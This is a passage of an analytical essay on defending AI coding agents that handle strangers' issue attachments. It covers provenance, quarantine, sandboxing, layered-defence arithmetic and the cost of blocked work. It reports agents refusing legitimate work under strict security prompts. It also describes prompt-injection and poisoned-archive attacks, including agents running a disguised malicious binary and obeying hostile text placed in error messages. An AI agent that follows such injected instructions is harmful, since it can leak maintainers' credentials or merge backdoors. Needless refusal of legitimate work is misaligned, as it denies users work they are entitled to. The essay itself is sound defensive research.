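### What this means for files attached to issues

A file attached to an issue normally has no provenance, and its GitHub download address is not a substitute. A strict provenance requirement would keep such files out of the project's build and tests.

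When someone offers a compiled program as a fix, the project loses little by applying the strict rule, because the maintainer can ask for the source code instead, review it, and build it on the project's own system.

The maintainer should then delete any compiled copy that came with the source. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes a demonstration by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, in which a project contained a malicious program next to a harmless source file with a matching name. Claude Code and Codex assumed the program had been compiled from that source and ran it. The malicious program would not have run if the agents had compiled the source themselves and used only the result, though they would still have needed a sandbox for the build.

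Provenance is much less useful for files that reproduce a bug. A photograph isn't built from source code, so a user who finds one that crashes the image library can't supply an attestation for it. The maintainer can still keep the photograph out of the repository by adding a test image that the project generates. If the generated image doesn't trigger the crash, the maintainer has to choose between storing a file of unknown origin and having no permanent test for the bug.

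When a file comes with an attestation, the project's settings must name the repository it should come from. An agent that took the repository's name from the issue could check the attacker's program against the attacker's own repository, and the check would succeed. Ordinary software should make the comparison and block the file if the check fails, so that the agent can't work around the result.

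Provenance can also make a successful attack look more trustworthy. If a maintainer merges an agent's patch that includes a backdoored dependency, the project's build system will compile the new release and sign an accurate attestation. Users who check it will see that the release came from the right project and source, and they will install the backdoor. Provenance checks therefore don't protect users from malicious changes that the maintainer missed when reviewing the agent's patch.

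Missing provenance is weak evidence against a package, because npm does not require it and many honest developers have never set it up. A project that refused every dependency without an attestation might have to replace packages it has used safely for years. It could more easily start by requiring attestations for new dependencies, particularly any that an agent adds after reading a stranger's issue.

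## Where the four approaches disagree: one archive followed through each

Suppose an open-source project maintains a parser, a program that reads configuration files and turns them into data for other software. A user reports that it crashes on some files. An account with no association with the project then posts an archive in the thread and says it fixes the crash. The archive in this invented case contains three items:

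- **A changed source file**, which stops the crash but also removes a check that prevents the parser from reading files outside its own folder.
- **A test fixture**, a sample configuration file that really does trigger the crash.
- **A compiled helper**, which the poster says rebuilds the parser's lookup tables. It actually sends any passwords and tokens it can find to the attacker.

The maintainers know none of this when they assign the issue to a coding agent.

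### Each defence on its own

If the project relies on recognition, the agent receives the whole archive and has to notice the danger itself. The helper is a compiled program, so reading it reveals little, though the agent may notice that it's odd for a small repair to need one. The source file is harder to judge because its main change is correct, and spotting the problem requires knowing why the parser had the check that is now missing. If the tool asks a person to approve the helper, someone who has already approved dozens of harmless requests that day may approve this one without checking it.

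Under exclusion, an author filter removes the comment and its link to the archive, so nothing harmful reaches the agent. But the project loses the fixture, which may be the only file that shows how to trigger the crash. If a maintainer approves the comment to get the fixture, the agent also receives the link to everything else in the archive.

With containment, the agent can run the helper in a sandbox that holds no credentials and blocks contact with the attacker. The agent then copies the stranger's source file into the project, the fixture no longer crashes the parser, and the tests pass. But the resulting patch lacks the check, so the project is about to merge a security hole even though the sandbox worked as intended.

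If the project requires proof of origin, it rejects the helper because the helper has no attestation from a build system the project trusts. The fixture has no attestation either, and nobody could produce a useful one. Provenance could at best establish who wrote the source file, and the maintainers would still have to notice the missing check.

The helper is therefore the easiest item to stop, and it is also the most obviously malicious. The source file is harder to stop because the project needs a similar change.

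### A combined design

A project could use the defences together in five stages:

| Stage | What happens | What may cross to the next stage | What may not cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Software moves the archive to storage the agent can't reach and records its hash | That exact copy | The link, or any later version of the file |
| Inspection without execution | Isolated software unpacks the archive and identifies each file by its contents | The fixture; the maintainer alone may also read the source as text | The helper and any hidden settings |
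| Disposable machine | The project's current parser opens the fixture, without secrets or network access | A short record of whether the parser crashed and in which function | Printed output and changed files |
| Rewriting | An agent that has not seen the archive repairs the project's own source and writes a script to generate a similar fixture | A text patch limited to the parser and its tests | The stranger's files; changes to workflows, lockfiles or tool settings |
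| Clean rebuild | A new machine builds the patched source and runs the tests before anyone merges it | The test results and the patch, for the maintainer to review | Anything compiled at an earlier stage |

The program that unpacks the archive needs its own isolation, because an attacker can build an archive that exploits it. The fixture could also take over the parser and falsify the record of the crash. To limit the damage, the project can accept only the names of its own functions in that record. A false name would waste the agent's time, but it couldn't contain a command or a web address.

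In the example, the helper never runs. The check missing from the archive also stays in the project, because the agent starts from the project's current source, which still has it. But the agent could remove the check by mistake or introduce a different weakness. *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* describes attacks that make agents write patches that pass every test but contain vulnerable code. For one type of weakness that exposes private information, the attack succeeded 40.7% of the time against GPT-5 mini running in OpenHands. So a maintainer still has to read the patch, including the lines it removes.

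The short record will sometimes leave out details the agent needs to repair a bug. Hu and colleagues tested this in Twin Agent by varying the length limit on hints from 50 to 200 characters. Longer hints helped the agent repair more bugs but also made attacks more successful. The repair test used only 20 tasks, so it doesn't establish a best length for other projects.

### Published designs that combine controls

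GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design for Agentic Workflows with similar stages. The agent runs in its own container behind a firewall, while separate containers hold the keys for the model and for GitHub. The agent can read from GitHub but can only propose changes, which the system holds until the agent has finished. Ordinary software then checks that the owner allowed each kind of change, removes secrets and enforces limits, such as three pull requests per run. The system also keeps logs at each boundary so that a maintainer can reconstruct what the agent tried to do.

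GitHub's *Threat Detection* adds a scan of the agent's output and patches before the system applies them, which might catch the missing check in the parser. *Under the hood* describes no quarantine for attachments and no second agent to rewrite a stranger's fix, so the scan and the human reviewer would be the only protection against a bad source file.

Other guidance covers parts of the problem. NVIDIA recommends keeping secrets from the agent and preventing code and credentials from accumulating in each sandbox. It leaves the user to deal with inaccurate or manipulated output, so the user would have to do the missing check. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, recommends treating issues, comments and pull requests as untrusted and reviewing the agent's work for unexpected changes.

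### The arithmetic of layers

Combining defences helps less if they fail on the same attacks. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts with archives like this one, and intake (quarantine and inspection) stops half of them, a hypothetical figure. Suppose also that a system like AgentBouncer, which checks what programs do as they run, lets through 7.06% of all attempts, which was AgentBouncer's failure rate on the poisoned repositories that Joos and Pradel tested.

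If the two layers fail independently, 7.06% of the 500 attempts that pass intake succeed, or about 35. But a well-disguised archive may be more likely to pass both. If every attempt that could get past the runtime check also gets past intake, about 71 succeed, the same number as without intake, even though intake stopped 500 attempts.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives a formula for the cases in between. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of attacks that get past each layer, and ρ the correlation between the layers' failures. The share that gets past both is:

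p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.0706, 35 attacks in 1,000 succeed if the correlation is zero, and the full 71 succeed if it is only 0.28. When one layer fails much more often than the other, even a low correlation can mean that every attack that gets past the stronger layer also gets past the weaker one.

The formula assumes that both layers examine the same input, but in the combined design, inspection removes the helper before anything runs, so the later stages have an easier problem. The 7.06% is also uncertain because it comes from six successes in 85 attempts. The true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 15%, so the total could be between 15 and 75 even if the failures are independent.

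### Tests of several layers together

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different checks miss the same harmful actions. One check was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. The checks had to stop 560 harmful actions that an agent might propose, such as dangerous shell commands.

The fixed rules missed 13.4% of the actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their failures were independent, about 1.4% of the actions would get past both, and 1.3% did. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independent failures would let about 1.1% past both, but 5.2% got through. Using judges from different companies made little difference.

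A project that already has a model judging files may therefore gain more from a fixed rule than from another model, but only if the rule catches something the model misses. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's own miss rate fell from 13.4% to 10.0%, but the extra rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

The 1,000 archives would produce about 36 successful attacks with the typical overlap between rules and a judge in Yang's data, and about 53 with the typical overlap between two judges. These figures only illustrate the effect, since Yang did not test archives, intake or AgentBouncer. Yang also did not establish that the rules and judges were independent, and no attacker adapted to them. On a separate collection of risky commands, the overlap between rules and judges was about halfway between none and complete. Joos and Pradel built their attacks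 from that collection, so the lower figure of 36 may not apply to AgentBouncer.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a full set of defences in systems where several agents exchange messages. Signed messages, cleaned text, limited permissions and monitoring for unusual behaviour together reduced successful injections from 31.2% to 4.2%. Some of the remaining attacks used text structures that the filter had not seen before. This is good evidence that layering defences can help, but the systems were not coding agents and the attacks did not include a stranger's program.

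### Whether to run a stranger's reproducer

So far, the project's own parser has opened the stranger's fixture, but nobody has run the stranger's code. Suppose instead that the fixture alone doesn't crash the parser, and the poster says the helper has to feed it to the parser in small pieces. Some real bugs depend on timing like this. The project then has to run the helper, ask for its source, or leave the bug alone.

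The case for running it is that a disposable machine contains nothing worth stealing, and the maintainers may have no other way to see the crash. The main objection is that the agent will read whatever the helper prints. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, studied agents working on software in which an attacker controlled one running component, such as a backend service. They gave the agents the same malicious text in three places:

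| Where the agent found the text | GPT-5.4-mini followed it | Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed it |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging file | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error returned after the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

A reproducer can return the same kind of error, so an agent that resists hostile instructions in an issue may still follow them in the reproducer's output. Commercial products did better, but in a wider set of attacks through these errors, Fu and colleagues still succeeded 61.3% of the time against Codex and 58.7% against Claude Code.

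A sandbox around the helper doesn't protect an agent that runs outside the sandbox with more access and reads the helper's full output. The project should ask for the helper's source first. If it still has to run the helper, only the short record of the crash should leave the disposable machine. This limit will be too restrictive for some bugs, which a maintainer may have to investigate by hand.

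Researchers could settle this by giving agents the same real bugs under three conditions: without the reproducer, with only a short record of its result, and with its full output. They would then count the bugs fixed and the attacks that succeeded, including any that took effect after the merge. If the full output led to few extra repairs, there would be little reason to allow it. The TrojanBench tasks in *Trojan Horse* (2026) would be a useful starting point because they include real bugs that an agent must reproduce and repair in a poisoned project, though researchers would need to move the malicious material from the project to a posted archive.

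### Whether fixed rules or judgement should decide

A fixed rule against compiled files from strangers stops the helper, however convincing the comment is. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support for such rules. In its tests, a fixed filter on the model's output kept the secret from leaking in all 15,000 attacks. A combination of defences that relied on the model made the worst leaks less severe but did not stop every leak.

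A bad repair is much harder to filter than a known secret. No simple rule can detect that the parser needs the missing check, because removing code is a normal part of fixing bugs. Rules also do badly on cases they were not written to cover. Yang's fixed rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in one such set, about cloud services and build systems.

For the archive, it makes sense to let fixed rules decide which file types may cross a boundary and let a model or person judge the source. The model could reject a file the rules allow but could not release one they block. A person's approval should cover one run of one exact file. NVIDIA considers it inadequate to approve an action once and then allow it repeatedly.

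A test needs to measure how many disguised fixes get past both the rules and the judge. The attacker should know how both work and have time to adapt. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, one defence leaked secrets in 0.4% of attempts over 25 rounds but in 3.8% over 277 rounds. A short test could therefore make either approach look much safer than it is.

### How much harmless work may fail

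The number of harmless actions a defence blocks is a common basis for comparison, but it can overstate how much the defence disrupts an agent's work. AgentBouncer refused at least one request in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but more than 90% of the affected calls still worked. At AgentSentinel's failure rate of 2.48%, a task with 40 harmless calls would have about a 63% chance of at least one failure if failures were independent, but the agent could usually recover by retrying.

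A rejected bug report is harder to recover from. If the parser project discards the fixture, the agent can't get the file by retrying, because it has never seen it. The person who posted a harmless file may also give up after one rejection.

When attacks are rare, even an accurate check can reject many more harmless files than hostile ones. Suppose one in 1,000 archives from strangers is hostile, and a check catches every hostile archive but also rejects 2% of the harmless ones. It would reject about 20 harmless archives for every attack it stopped. These numbers are invented, but the risk of rejecting harmless files is a good reason to quarantine a suspicious file instead of deleting it, so that a maintainer can still release it.

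Fu and colleagues found a similar problem with security instructions in an agent's prompt. General warnings had little effect, while explicit restrictions stopped many attacks but also made agents refuse a substantial amount of legitimate work. A project that publishes password software might accept those refusals, but a small project with no secrets on its test machines might not.

No single failure rate will be acceptable to every project. To choose one sensibly, maintainers need to know how many attacks a defence prevents, how many real bugs remain unfixed because of it, and how long useful reports wait. Researchers could measure all three by running several defences on copies of the same backlog of outside reports, with a few hostile archives added.

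### Whether maintainers or platforms should pay

Even if the combined design works, somebody has to build it, pay for the disposable machines and review the files it holds back. Many maintainers are volunteers, and AI is already adding to their work. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) calls this extra work a "mounting operational challenge" for open source. *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) warns that coding agents can create security risks in important files faster than people can review them.

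Platforms are better placed to provide the protections that every project needs. GitHub could build attachment quarantine once and turn it on for everyone, whereas maintainers building their own would make many different mistakes. GitHub already does something similar with pull requests. According to its *Security Best Practices*, Agentic Workflows triggered by a pull request ignore those from forks unless the owner allows them.

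A platform-wide rule has drawbacks too. Projects that depend on outside contributors may have to turn it off, and a flaw in a shared control can affect all its users at once. Only a maintainer can decide whether the parser needs its missing check, although the platform can help by drawing attention to the removed lines.

The fairest division is probably for platforms to pay for isolation, quarantine and safe defaults, while maintainers decide what the project needs and which exceptions to allow. A platform could test this by turning on all the controls for a random selection of projects that agree to take part, then comparing them with similar projects that have to set up the controls themselves. The useful measures would be the hours maintainers spend on each outside report, the share of projects that keep the protections on, and the number of harmful changes that get through.
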